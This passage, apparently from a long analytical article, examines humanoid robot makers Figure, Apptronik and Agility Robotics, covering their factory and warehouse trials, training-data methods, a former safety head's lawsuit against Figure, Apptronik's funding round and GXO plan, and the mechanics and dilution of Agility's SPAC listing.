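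The trial was an achievement, since the robot handled production parts on an active line for months, and BMW confirmed the approximate number of parts to *Forbes*. But it was small. A person working 40 hours a week would work 1,250 hours in about 31 weeks, which would cost the employer $50,000 at a hypothetical $40 an hour. At that wage, the memo's price of $90,000 a year would pay for itself after 2,250 hours of work at a person's speed. One ten-hour shift every weekday comes to 2,600 hours a year, so the price is plausible if nobody has to attend to the robot. The memo's number of robots is much harder to defend, because the trial had enough work for only one.

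### The return to BMW and the June video

In 2026 BMW and Figure moved on to a harder job with the current model, Figure 03. Torka calls the job sequencing in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to pick them out and put them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The robot cannot repeat one fixed movement, because the parts lie differently each time and may cover each other. It also has to step and shift its weight while it reaches, and then pull the heavy trolley.

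Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this the "first demonstration" of Figure 03 in a logistics task at the plant. In June, Adcock promoted it with a video of Figure robots pulling heavy carts in the factory. The table compares what he and BMW each told *Forbes* about the project, as relayed by 周.

| | Adcock and the video | BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Robots on site | six to eight | two or three |
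| Robots at work in the video | four appear | one did the work, and the other three took no part |
| Kind of project | he was fairly sure that BMW was paying for all the robots | a test outside production |
| Situation in October 2026 | Figure was working to deliver more robots to its customers | the test was over, and no Figure robots were running at the plant |

Figure also sent five to ten employees to make sure the filming went smoothly. Companies commonly send staff to a demonstration, and one robot did complete the task. But a viewer who saw four robots in a working factory would have been misled about how many BMW was using. BMW's own announcement presented the project as the next step after a "successful deployment" and looked forward to "deploying" Figure 03, without mentioning that this would be a test outside production. Even in late October, 东方财富网 described Figure 03 as already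 sorting parts on BMW's line for long stretches without help.

UPS is the other large customer that reports have linked to Figure, and 周 counts the fleets expected at BMW and UPS among the main justifications for the 2025 valuation. There is no sign of a UPS fleet yet. A spokesperson for the union that represents UPS drivers said UPS had not notified it of any test of Figure robots, which the company must do if a test might affect employees. UPS could still have tested the robots somewhere that did not affect union members, but it would have difficulty hiding a large deployment in its sorting centres from the union. Figure has also named the retail group Catalyst Brands as a customer, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

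Figure seems to have kept most of its robots on its campus, presumably for testing and training. Adcock said in November that it had "well over a thousand" there, along with 700 to 800 staff, and the company had only recently finished its 1,000th Figure 03.

### Figure 03 and the Helix model

Figure unveiled Figure 03 in October 2025. The robot has soft parts to make collisions less harmful, charges wirelessly, and has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingers. It costs 90% less to make than Figure 02, according to Koetsier. Adcock says that Figure's factory, BotQ, could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate. If it reaches that rate, the factory would have enough capacity to build 100,000 robots in four years, which requires 25,000 a year. Figure has finished designing its next model, Figure 04, and is testing the parts, but has not said when it will unveil the robot.

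Figure develops its own software. OpenAI, which had invested in 2024, at first developed models for the robots with Figure, but the partnership ended within a year. OpenAI says Figure repeatedly missed agreed deadlines and could not give its researchers the hardware and software support they needed. Figure says its own team was making faster progress and that it ended the partnership itself.

Its vision-language-action model, Helix, has three layers that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction. A faster layer, System 1, turns sensor readings into target positions for the joints, and the fastest, System 0, keeps the robot balanced as it moves to them. Before the second version, System 1 controlled only the upper body, using camera images and joint positions, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. It now also receives images from the palm cameras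 and signals from the fingertips, and it controls the legs, torso, head, arms and individual fingers together. This helps with tasks such as sequencing, where the robot may have to take a step to reach a part. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once.

Figure relies increasingly on videos of people to teach its robots to handle objects. *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Figure's investor Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes where Figure could collect these videos. It also reported that robots trained only on video from a person's point of view could find their way through cluttered rooms. Navigation is easier to learn from video than using hands, because a video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses, and a robot's hand is built differently from a person's.

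Figure hopes that quantity will make up for this. Its Index programme pays people to record everyday tasks with a phone app. By October 2026 it had collected 37.5 million videos, with 210,000 people in 112 countries uploading each week. Figure was taking in 81 minutes of video every second, or about 117,000 hours a day. At that rate, its weekly data bill of $8.1 million works out to about $10 per hour of video. That is cheap compared with paying an operator to control an expensive robot, but whether it is good value depends on how much a robot learns from an hour of such video.

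### Trials in 30 homes

Figure's best evidence that the method works comes from household trials. In September 2026 it reported that Helix 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had not trained. Before training on the Index videos, the success rate in unfamiliar homes was 9%, according to 东方财富网. An improvement this large is hard to explain by luck. If the trials were independent, the true rate would probably be between about 52% and 61%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each home had 14 trials on average and a robot that struggles in one home will probably struggle there repeatedly. Nobody outside the company has tested the robots in homes.

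A success rate of 56% is also far too low for useful housework, which consists of many tasks in a row. At that rate, the robot would complete five tasks in a row only about 6% of the time (0.56⁵). To complete ten in a row 90% of the time, it would have to succeed at each about 99% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again would do better, so the ability to recover may matter more than the success rate on the first attempt.

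Adcock wants a robot to be able to do such long jobs in a home it has never seen, such as washing a basket of laundry from start to finish. In a podcast published in mid-November, he said he hoped that robots could do chores for several hours in any home within six months, but that he could not promise it. He is optimistic partly because of a new model, which Figure trained with more data and computing power than any of its earlier models. He told his staff that it had given him a first impression of "baby AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things a person can), but he gave no test results for it. He says that Figure would offer robots to consumers only once they had proved safe and reliable, and that households would probably lease them. Rodney Brooks, who co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that humanoids are still far from safe enough for homes.

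### The Gruendel lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, two months after it announced the Series C. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull.

According to Gruendel, Adcock asked him in early 2025 what it would take to put robots into homes. He drew up a plan that focused on recognising nearby objects, so that the robot would not hit people or other living things. He claims that Adcock did not attend the related meetings or reply to messages about the plan. When he pressed for measures to reduce the risks, he says, another executive told him that Adcock would have them all shot if they did that.

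Gruendel also alleges that when a Figure 02 was set to strike as hard as it could in a test, the force of the blow was more than twice what is needed to break an adult's skull. He further alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a quarter-inch gash and narrowly missing an employee. The first claim concerns a deliberate test at maximum force, so it would not by itself show that the robot is dangerous in normal use. Any machine that can pull a loaded trolley can injure someone, and its safety depends on how reliably it detects people and limits its force. The refrigerator incident would be more worrying if it happened as he describes, because nobody had commanded the robot to strike.

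Figure disputes his account. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, that it meets the highest safety standards and that it will discredit his allegations in court. The case was still in progress in October 2026, and none of the claims had been tested at trial by early December.

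## Apptronik: $520 million and a contract that depends on trials

Apptronik, based in Austin, Texas, raised about half as much as Figure, at roughly a seventh of Figure's valuation. On 11 February 2026 it announced that it had closed a $520 million round, called the Series A-X. It named Google, Mercedes-Benz and the investment firms B Capital and PEAK6 as returning investors. AT&T Ventures, the farm-machinery maker John Deere and the Qatar Investment Authority, which invests the Qatari state's money, invested for the first time. Google and Mercedes-Benz also have a commercial interest in the robots.

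The $520 million extended a 2025 Series A (usually a company's first main venture round) of $415 million, bringing it to more than $935 million. Apptronik said it had raised nearly $1 billion in total, so at most about $65 million came from outside the Series A. Koetsier (2026) writes in *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids With Plan For Up To 1,000 Apptronik* that the company raised nearly $1 billion earlier in 2026, but that figure is the total since its founding.

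### One price, several valuations

Apptronik said only that its valuation was three times that of the first Series A. The press gave several figures, which probably all describe the same deal. During the talks, The Information reported that Apptronik was raising at least $400 million at a pre-money valuation of $5 billion. Adding the full $520 million gives $5.52 billion, which matches the "more than $5.5 billion" that Bloomberg reported. The $5.3 billion in Dallas Innovates may come from an earlier stage of the round. Apptronik told the US securities regulator in November 2025 that it had raised $331 million, and adding that to $5 billion gives $5.33 billion. If this explanation is right, the extension's investors bought 9.4% of the company.

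The first Series A would then have valued Apptronik at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, depending on whether one divides the pre-money or the post-money figure by three. If that was a post-money valuation, the first investors got 23% to 25% of the company for their $415 million. The investors in the extension paid about 25% more for a stake about 40% as large.

B Capital, which had also invested in the first Series A, led the extension, according to The Information. As with Parkway and Align at Figure, this makes the price somewhat weaker evidence of the company's value than a price set by a new investor. But B Capital had to pay that price for its new shares, and the Qatari fund, John Deere and AT&T had no earlier stake to mark up.

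### Why a company extends a round

An extension usually keeps the earlier round's price, as Figure's apparently did, but Apptronik's price had roughly tripled. In economic terms this was a new round, and many companies would have called it a Series B.

Apptronik says it took more money because investors kept approaching it after the first Series A. It doesn't explain why it extended the Series A instead of opening a new named round, but one possible reason is that an extension can be faster. In a new round, a lead investor usually negotiates new rights, and the existing investors have to agree to them. An extension can reuse most of the old terms, and the company can take the money as it arrives. Apptronik had received well over half of the $520 million about three months before it announced the round.

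Existing investors may also prefer an extension because investors in a new round sometimes demand to be repaid first if the company is sold. Apptronik's terms are not public, but suppose that all its Series A investors have the right to recover what they paid, and that the company is later sold for $600 million. If the extension's investors ranked first, they would recover their $520 million and leave $80 million for those who put in the first $415 million. If both groups ranked equally, each would recover 64%, which is about $334 million for the extension's investors and $266 million for the earlier ones.

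A third reason to extend the Series A is that investors often expect a company raising a Series B to have a product that customers are buying, and in February 2026 Apptronik was still running pilots. It could save the Series B for the launch of a commercial robot, when it might get a higher price. The letters are therefore a poor guide to how much money a company has raised. Apptronik's Series A alone is larger than the just over $700 million that Figure had raised in total before its Series C.

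### From a university lab to Apollo

Apptronik grew out of the Human Centered Robotics Lab at the University of Texas at Austin. Austin Technology Incubator's *Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz Enter Commercial Agreement to Pilot Apollo Humanoid Robot* dates the company's founding to 2016. The company says it worked on 15 robots, including NASA's humanoid Valkyrie, before its current humanoid, Apollo. NASA first showed Valkyrie in 2013, before the company existed, so people at the university must have done the earliest part of that work.

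This history gives Apptronik more experience with hardware than most humanoid startups have. But a warehouse robot has to work through whole shifts, while a research robot can be useful even if engineers have to repair it after every test. NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026) describes one job Apollo is meant to do. A self-driving train can pull boxes through a warehouse but cannot load or unload itself, so Apollo would take the boxes from the shelves and carry them to a pallet. NASA says the robot does this "as easily as anyone", but Apptronik has not published results that support this claim.

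### Robot Park

On 30 June 2026 Apptronik opened an enlarged training site in Austin called Robot Park, which covers nearly 90,000 square feet (about 8,400 square metres). Robots there practise logistics, manufacturing and retail tasks to produce training data. The company also presented Apollo 2, the robot that does this work, which had already been in use for more than a year. Apollo 2 is a platform for collecting data. According to Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026), the commercial product will be its successor, Apollo 3.

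The data goes into Gemini Robotics, a family of AI models for robots from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Apptronik has described the training cycle only in outline, but for a job such as kitting, which means collecting the parts for one product in a tray, it would typically run as follows:

1. Engineers set up shelves, bins and parts that resemble the customer's.
2. An operator uses teleoperation to record Apollo 2 filling trays.
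3. Google DeepMind and Apptronik use the recordings to train and refine a model.
4. The robot tries the job by itself with the new model, and a computer records these attempts too.
5. Engineers look at the failures and decide what to record next. If the robot keeps dropping shiny plastic bags, for example, the operators record more trays with shiny bags in them.

The cycle then starts again. Apptronik also uses physics simulations to develop its software and design its hardware. It has set up similar data collection at Google DeepMind and at customers' sites, including those of Mercedes-Benz and the warehouse operator GXO. Recordings from a real warehouse are useful because they contain damaged boxes, poor light and people walking past, which engineers might not think to reproduce in Austin.

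Apptronik has not published how many hours of data it has collected. Its chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the company had built "hundreds" of Apollo 2 robots but declined to say how many of them customers were using, Sriram reported for Reuters. If 200 robots each recorded for six hours every weekday, they would collect 6,000 hours a week. Figure was taking in about 117,000 hours of video a day from people's phones, which is more than 130 times as much per week.

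An hour of data from Apollo is worth more, though, because it contains the robot's own joint movements. The disagreement over the two methods is mainly about how much more. If one hour of robot data were as useful for training a model as 130 hours of phone video, the hypothetical fleet would keep up with Figure. If it were less useful, Apptronik would need more robots and operators, and its data would still cost more per hour.

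With the partnership, Apptronik does not have to build its own large AI model, as Figure and NEURA do, but it depends on Google for the software that decides how its robots move. It is unclear whether Google is allowed to use what it learns from Apollo in models for other robot makers. If it is, Apptronik's lasting advantage would have to come mostly from its hardware and customers.

### Legs or wheels

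Apollo 2 comes with either legs or a wheeled base. Apptronik designed the wheeled version to meet existing safety standards for industrial mobile robots, which makes it easier to bring into a customer's building. The company is still refining the safety and reliability of the walking version. Barry Phillips, its chief commercial officer, said Apptronik offers both bases because customers wanted adaptable automation.

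This supports the view that many customers need a humanoid's arms more than its legs. It also gives Apptronik a way to earn money before walking robots are safe enough to work near people. But a wheeled Apollo faces more competition, since many companies can put two arms on a mobile base. Investors who paid for a robot that can go anywhere a person can may also value the wheeled version less.

### Up to 1,000 robots for GXO

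GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, began working with Apptronik in 2024 on what it then called a two-phase research and development programme. In November 2026 the companies announced a much larger plan to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), they will expand their joint trials in working warehouses starting in 2027, and measure each use of the robot against jointly agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027, and the companies then "intend to progress toward" a worldwide rollout.

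The trials will cover moving boxes and totes, packing, sorting, and two kinds of picking. In goods-to-person picking, conveyors or wheeled robots bring the stock to a fixed station, so Apollo would hardly need to walk. In person-to-goods picking, it would have to travel along the aisles and find each item on the shelves. The companies could therefore succeed with some jobs and drop others, which may be one reason the number of robots is only a maximum.

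Koetsier calls the plan one of the biggest commitments to humanoids in logistics. 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), a Taiwanese report citing unnamed foreign media, describes the document as a letter of intent, which normally does not oblige either side to complete a deal. That description fits the word "intend" better. Under a conditional order, a customer promises to take the robots if they meet agreed specifications. It is not clear that GXO has promised that, so it might be free to order fewer robots, or none, even if the trials succeed.

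Apptronik and GXO have not disclosed what GXO must pay if the trials fail. GXO probably owes nothing for the 1,000 robots then, because the rollout depends on the trials succeeding, but it may be paying for the trials. The expanded trials had not begun as of early December 2026. Apptronik has less than a year between their start and the planned first deployment.

Apollo reached 96% of the human baseline in early tests of tasks such as kitting, according to 商傳媒. This would be a very good result if the robot worked alone for a whole shift, but the report does not give the length of the tests, the error rate or the amount of human help. The help matters most for the cost. Ten such robots with one attendant would do the work of 9.6 people for one person's wages plus the robots' fees, but GXO would save no labour if every robot needed its own attendant. The tests presumably used Apollo 2, so Apptronik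 would have to show that Apollo 3 performs at least as well.

### Who carries the cost

GXO would use the robots as a service, paying a regular fee for working robots instead of buying them. Apptronik, rather than GXO, would have to pay for the robots in advance and bear the risk that they don't work or soon become outdated.

In an invented example, Apptronik builds a robot for $60,000, charges $4,000 a month for it and spends $1,500 of that on maintenance and support. It recovers the cost of the robot after 24 months. A fleet of 1,000 would require $60 million up front. If GXO could return a robot after six months, Apptronik would have recovered only $15,000 and would have to find another customer for a used machine. Part of the $520 million may therefore go into robots that Apptronik continues to own.

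Even the full 1,000 robots would account for only a small part of Apptronik's $5.5 billion valuation. At $90,000 per robot per year, the optimistic price in the memo to Figure's investors, they would bring in $90 million a year. At ten times annual revenue, that business would be worth $900 million, or about a sixth of the valuation. GXO could eventually buy more, since 1,000 robots is about one for each of its sites and equal to less than 1% of its workforce of 150,000. Success there would also help Apptronik win other customers.

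GXO has good reasons to be careful. Koetsier reports that it has run more than 45 humanoid pilots, and its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has acknowledged that it has not yet seen the full return on its investment. Brady (2026), in *GXO CEO*, reported Kelleher's view that businesses need robots with better hands, not Olympic-level athletic ability. Two weeks before the Apptronik announcement, Peachey (2026), in *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, reported that GXO was extending its use of Agility's Digit. GXO is also testing robots from a third company, Reflex Robotics. It can therefore compare the three companies' robots in its own buildings and give the work to whichever does it best.

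### Mercedes-Benz and the manufacturing plans

Mercedes-Benz had already agreed to test Apollo in its factories when it bought shares in Apptronik. It invested in the first Series A, when that round stood at $403 million, and signed a further agreement on pilots at the same time. According to its lawyers at Hughes Hubbard, Apollo's tasks included delivering kits of parts to the assembly line and inspecting components. Both are sensible places to start, because a late kit or a second inspection is a smaller problem than a badly fitted part in a finished car.

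Apptronik's statements suggest that its robots are not yet doing regular production work at Mercedes-Benz, although NASA wrote in January 2026 that Apollo robots were helping people in factories to build the carmaker's vehicles. In June Apptronik listed Mercedes-Benz among the customers where Apollo 2 was collecting training data, and Cardenas said that pilots would continue through the year, with "real production versions" from 2027. Neither Apptronik nor Mercedes-Benz has published how many robots are in the factories or how much work they do without an operator.

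In 2025, Apptronik and Jabil, which builds products that other companies design, announced that Jabil would try Apollo in its own factories and eventually produce it. Apptronik already makes robots itself, and part of the $520 million is meant to increase production, but it has not given a capacity figure to compare with NEURA's 6,000 humanoids a year. It may need far fewer at first, since delivering 1,000 robots to GXO between late 2027 and late 2030 would take about 330 a year, and Apptronik has already built hundreds of Apollo 2. But Apollo 3 will need its own parts and assembly process, and the company plans to start producing it in the same year that the GXO trials have to succeed.

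## Agility Robotics: the stock market listing step by step

Agility Robotics, based in Salem, Oregon, is the only one of the four companies whose shares the public can buy. Its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, make its deal the easiest to examine.

### The cash in trust

The listing began with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a SPAC (a listed shell company) run by dealmaker Michael Klein's firm, Churchill Capital Group. In December 2025 it sold 41.4 million units to the public at $10 each. Each unit consisted of one share and one-tenth of a warrant, and a whole warrant lets its holder buy one share for $11.50. The SPAC's filing on Equibles shows that all $414 million raised went into a trust account. Churchill XI kept nearly all of it in US Treasury bills, according to edgar.tools' *Churchill Capital Corp XI Fair Value Disclosure*.

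The buyers did not know which company Churchill XI would merge with, so they had a right of redemption. Once the SPAC had found a company, holders could exchange their shares for a proportional part of the trust, including interest. By November 2026 this came to $10.287364 per share. A holder who had bought in December and redeemed earned 2.9% in less than a year and kept the warrants.

Klein's side, the sponsor, earns its money mainly from founder shares, which it buys before the SPAC lists and which become ordinary shares at the merger. Churchill Capital Corp XI's *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) lists 13.8 million of them, one for every three shares sold to the public. A sponsor typically pays about $25,000 for all its founder shares. If there is no merger, the SPAC returns the trust to the public and the founder shares are worthless, so the sponsor has a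 strong incentive to complete a deal. The managers of Figure's single-company funds had a similar incentive. Churchill XI's sponsor also bought 500,000 units for $5 million, but its founder shares would be worth $13.8 million even at $1 a share, so it could profit from a merger that lost most of the public's money.

### From the agreement to the vote

On 24 June 2026, Churchill XI and Agility agreed to merge at a pre-money valuation of $2.5 billion. In such a merger, the private company's owners exchange their shares for new shares in the listed company. According to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value* (2026), an automated summary of the SEC filing of 6 November, each old Agility share became 9.202 new ones, valued at the trust's $10.287364 per share. An employee with 1,000 old shares would have received 9,202 new ones, worth about $94,700 at that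 price.

Before the announcement, Churchill XI's shares traded close to the value of the cash behind them. Google Finance's *Churchill Capital Corp XI* shows a price of $10.29 on 8 June. On 24 June the shares closed up 23% at $12.77, according to a Barron's report cited in humanoid.guide's *Agility Robotics SPAC deal would take Digit to Nasdaq*. Anyone who bought at that price paid about $2.50 more per share than they would get back by redeeming.

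The two companies then had to register the new shares on a Form S-4, a document that describes both businesses and the risks. They filed it on 4 September, and the SEC declared it effective on 13 October, according to secwatch.observer's *SEC declares effective Churchill XI/Agility Robotics S-4* (2026). The SEC checks that such a document discloses enough but does not judge whether the price is fair. Churchill XI could then put the merger to its shareholders, who met on 2 November. Either side could walk away if the deal had not closed by 31 December.

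### Voting yes and taking the cash

More than 84% of the votes cast on 2 November were in favour of the merger. Holders of 25,451,804 shares, about 61.5% of those sold to the public, chose to redeem their shares for cash, according to secwatch.observer's *Churchill XI holders approve Agility Robotics merger* (2026). Voting and redeeming are separate decisions, so a holder can approve the merger without wanting to own any of Agility.

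Even a shareholder who wants the cash has good reasons to vote for the merger. A SPAC normally pays these redemptions only if the merger closes. If it fails, the holder has to wait until the SPAC finds another company or gives up, and if the SPAC gives up, its warrants expire worthless. Suppose a fund bought ten units for $100 in December. In November it could redeem the ten shares for $102.87 and keep one warrant, which would have value only if a merger closed.

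If every holder who redeemed had voted against the merger, support could not have exceeded 54%, even counting the sponsor's shares. Many of them must therefore have voted yes or not voted at all. The 84% support is weak evidence that investors liked the deal, because holders could vote yes and still redeem their shares.

The redemptions are also hard to interpret, because many of the holders had probably never intended to own a robot maker. At the end of 2025, five investment funds together held about 13.9 million shares, a third of those sold to the public, according to *Churchill Capital Corp XI*, a page that tracks fund holdings. Some funds buy SPAC shares as a substitute for Treasury bills and redeem them whatever company the SPAC finds. The redeeming holders' names are not public, so it is unclear how many of the 25 million shares belonged to such funds.

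But even a fund with no interest in robots would rather sell its shares on the stock exchange for $12 than redeem them for $10.29. The high redemptions therefore suggest that by late October the market price had fallen to around the value of the trust, or that there were too few buyers to take so many shares at a higher price. Investors who thought Agility was worth much more than $2.5 billion could have bought the shares for little more than $10.29 and kept them, but too few did. Still, 61.5% is not especially high for a recent SPAC. Redemptions of more than 90% were common in 2022 and 2023.

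### Filling the gap

The trust's part of the money follows from the number of shares:

before redemptions: 41,400,000 × $10.287364 ≈ $425.9 million

paid to redeeming holders: 25,451,804 × $10.287364 ≈ $261.8 million

left for Agility: 15,948,196 × $10.287364 ≈ $164.1 million

The table adds the other two sources, in millions of dollars.

| Source | If nobody had redeemed, as planned in June | Actual |
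|---|---|---|
| Churchill XI's trust | 425.9 | 164.1 |
| PIPE | 201.0 | 201.0 |
| SAFEs | 0 | 100.0 |
| Total before costs | 626.9 | 465.1 |

SPACs often arrange a PIPE, a private share sale to chosen investors, because neither side knows in advance how much money will remain in the trust. PIPE investors commit when the companies announce the merger and have no right to redeem those shares. Agility's PIPE investors bought 20,102,500 shares at $10.00 each. The Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which already owned part of Agility and has a commercial interest in its robots, led the purchase. Other existing shareholders also took part, so new investors alone did not set the price, as was the case at Figure and Apptronik.

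Agility sold the SAFEs in July, after the agreement. Under a SAFE, the investor pays at once and receives shares only at a later financing or listing. Agility could not easily wait until November because it had $14.7 million in cash at the end of June, according to 智东西's *开盘大涨近80%！美国人形机器人第一股来了* (2026). At the merger, the SAFEs converted into 12,960,557 shares, which works out at about $7.72 each, 25% less than the $10.29 at which the merger valued Agility's other shares.

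Early investors normally get some discount for the risk that a merger fails, as this one still could have in July. But if the shares had really been worth $10.29, these investors would have gained a third in about four months. A company with many other offers would probably not have agreed to that, so the discount suggests that Agility's bargaining position was weaker than the $2.5 billion valuation implies.

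Agility also has to pay the costs of the deal out of the $465.1 million. The banks that sold Churchill XI's units in December had deferred up to $14.49 million of their fee until the merger. That is about 9% of what was left in the trust. Agility must also cover the fees of the lawyers, accountants and merger advisers.

### Who owns the company

The company had 242,089,880 shares when the merger closed on 4 November. The table combines figures from the filings to show how those shares were divided. The last group is what remains after subtracting the others, and the split assumes the sponsor kept all of its founder shares.

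| Holders | Shares (millions) | Part of the company | Price paid per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public holders who did not redeem | 15.9 | 6.6% | $10.00, or the market price if they bought later |
| Sponsor, founder shares | 13.8 | 5.7% | almost nothing |
| Sponsor, from its units | 0.5 | 0.2% | $10.00 |
| PIPE investors | 20.1 | 8.3% | $10.00 |
| SAFE investors | 13.0 | 5.4% | about $7.72 |
| Other former Agility holders | 178.8 | 73.8% | various, over 11 years |

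Dilution means that existing holders own a smaller part of the company because it has issued new shares. This doesn't harm them if the company receives as much money for the new shares as they are worth. It received almost none for the founder shares, and redemptions make this worse because they remove cash but leave the founder shares in place. Before the redemptions, the trust held $7.65 for each of the SPAC's 55.7 million shares, including the sponsor's. Afterwards, it held $5.42 for each of the remaining 30.2 million. The PIPE and the SAFEs raised the average to about $7.35 per new share.

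A rough estimate shows how much this matters. Suppose Agility's old shares really were worth $10.29 each. The merged company would then be worth those shares plus the cash:

(178.8 million × $10.29 + $465.1 million) ÷ 242.1 million ≈ $9.52 per share

Dilution by the sponsor and the SAFE investors would therefore cost the holders about 7% of the share's value, ignoring the deal's expenses.

Staff hold options and restricted stock units covering another 61.0 million shares, equal to a quarter of the existing shares. Options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. If all of them became shares, a 1% stake in the company would shrink to 0.8%. The $2.5 billion valuation already included most of these claims. Dividing it by the merger price of $10.287364 a share gives 243 million shares, but former Agility holders,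 including the SAFE investors, received only about 191.8 million. With all the staff's claims included, the merged company was worth about $3.1 billion at the merger price, or somewhat less because employees have to pay for option shares.

The warrants matter much less. The roughly 4.2 million warrants would increase the number of shares by 1.7%, and they dilute the other holders only when the shares are worth more than $11.50. At a share price of $15, for example, Agility would have to sell shares to the warrant holders at a $3.50 discount. Boardroom Alpha notes that one-tenth of a warrant per unit causes less dilution than the larger fractions in older SPACs.

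### The share price since listing

Agility's shares began trading under the symbol AGLT on 5 November. Rojas gives an opening price of $11.26, but 智东西 reports that the shares opened at $5.95, up from a previous close of $5, and reached $8.99 that day.

The price data support an opening price of $11.26. FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc*, updated on 18 November, shows a low of $6.28 and a high of $12.15 for the shares, so they cannot have opened at $5.95. A close of $5 on 4 November would also be strange, because holders had just been able to exchange their shares for $10.29 each. The lower figures are probably prices for the warrants, which began trading under AGLTW on the same day (Turoczy, 2026, *First humanoid robot on the street*). The right to buy a share for $11.50 could be worth more than $5 even when the share costs about $11, because such warrants usually last five years,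 which gives a volatile share plenty of time to rise.

By the afternoon of 18 November the shares had fallen to $6.94, 38% below the opening price. The stake valued at $2.5 billion in the merger was then worth about $1.7 billion. Holders who had redeemed their shares did better than those who kept them. The PIPE investors had lost 31% on paper and the SAFE investors 10%, while the sponsor's founder shares were still worth about $96 million.

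Dilution explains only a small part of this fall, since by the estimate above it would have reduced the price to about $9.50. The rest of the fall reflects that the investors who were trading valued Agility itself below the value set in the merger. But they were trading only a small part of the company. Existing Agility shareholders agreed to a lock-up that bars them from selling for 180 days, until early May 2027. Until then, the 15.9 million shares of the remaining public holders may make up much of the market. An average of 3.9 million shares changed hands each day, about a quarter of that number, so a few large orders could move the price substantially.

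The lock-up can distort the share price in both directions. It supports the price for now by keeping most sellers out of the market. But about 12 times as many shares as the public holders kept could come onto the market in May, and buyers know this and may wait. The lock-up ends early if the average price, weighted by trading volume, stays above $12.00 for 15 days. The shares would have to rise 73% from $6.94 to reach that level.

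Agility's own forecast gives another way to judge the valuation. The company expects to deploy about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030, according to The Robot Report, and its S-4 uses a rental price of $8,500 a month as an example. If 7,000 is the size of the working fleet and customers rent all of it, Agility would receive $714 million a year. The hypothetical investor from the Figure calculation would value that business at ten times its revenue and want a return of 20% a year for four years:

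value today = $7.14 billion ÷ 1.2⁴ ≈ $3.4 billion

To pay the merger price, which values the company at $3.1 billion, this investor would have to be about 90% sure that the forecast will come true. At $6.94 a share, which values the company at about $2.1 billion, the investor would have to be about 60% sure. That is still a lot of confidence in a company that had $1.8 million in revenue in 2025.

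### Why Agility chose a SPAC

Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told TechCrunch that the company wanted the first-mover advantage, according to 智东西. On the day of the listing, she added that being public gives Agility access to more resources (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*). Investors who want shares in a company that makes only humanoids have no other choice on the American market, and Agility can sell them more shares later. But these are mainly reasons to list, since an ordinary initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells its own new shares to the public, would have given Agility the same advantages.

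A SPAC merger fixes the price early, whereas in an IPO the company and its banks set it in the last days, after they have heard how much investors want to buy. With so little revenue, Agility might have found few IPO buyers at $2.5 billion or had to call off the sale. With a SPAC, it could negotiate the valuation with one sponsor that was keen to make a deal, and it could show investors its forecast for 2030. Companies in an IPO rarely publish forecasts because shareholders may sue if the forecasts turn out wrong. The disadvantage of a SPAC is that the amount raised remains uncertain until the redemption deadline, and Agility lost $261.8 million to redemptions.

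Agility could also have raised another private round, as its competitors did. The Next Web's *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (2026) notes that most of Agility's better-funded rivals have avoided SPACs. Perhaps private investors would not have accepted a $2.5 billion valuation, although Apptronik had obtained about twice that four months earlier. Agility has not said what other offers it had, but the discount on the SAFEs fits this explanation.

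Companies that list through SPACs have a poor record on average. Most of those that listed this way in the boom of 2020 and 2021 later traded far below $10, and some went bankrupt. One reason is dilution. Another is that SPACs attracted young companies with little revenue and ambitious forecasts, many of which might have done just as badly after an IPO. Agility also has little revenue and ambitious forecasts, although it got more cash from committed investors than from the trust.

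Klein's earlier SPACs have had very different results. He used them to take public the electric-car maker Lucid and the nuclear-power company Oklo, among others (Quartz, 2026). Lucid listed in 2021, and by mid-2025 its shares traded below $3. Oklo's shares lost about half their value on their first day in May 2024, but they traded above $100 in October 2025, when the company still had no working reactor.

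## Agility Robotics: what the accounts show

To merge with Churchill XI, Agility had to publish its accounts in the S-4. Figure and Apptronik are private companies and have published nothing comparable. The table gives Agility's main figures in millions of dollars. Revenue from deployments and services includes training and software support as well as robot subscriptions.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
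|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.31 | 1.78 | 0.17 |
| Part from deployments and services | 0.24 | 0.21 | at most 0.17 |
| Net loss | 70.6 | 138 | 362 |

Most of Agility's loss in the first half of 2026 was non-cash. Its operations used $86.2 million in cash over that period, according to *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The other $276 million or so, about three-quarters of the loss, must be mostly non-cash cost, and share-based pay is a large part of it. A company that pays its staff partly in shares has to record the value of those shares as a cost. No cash leaves the company, but the other shareholders bear the cost because their stakes are diluted.

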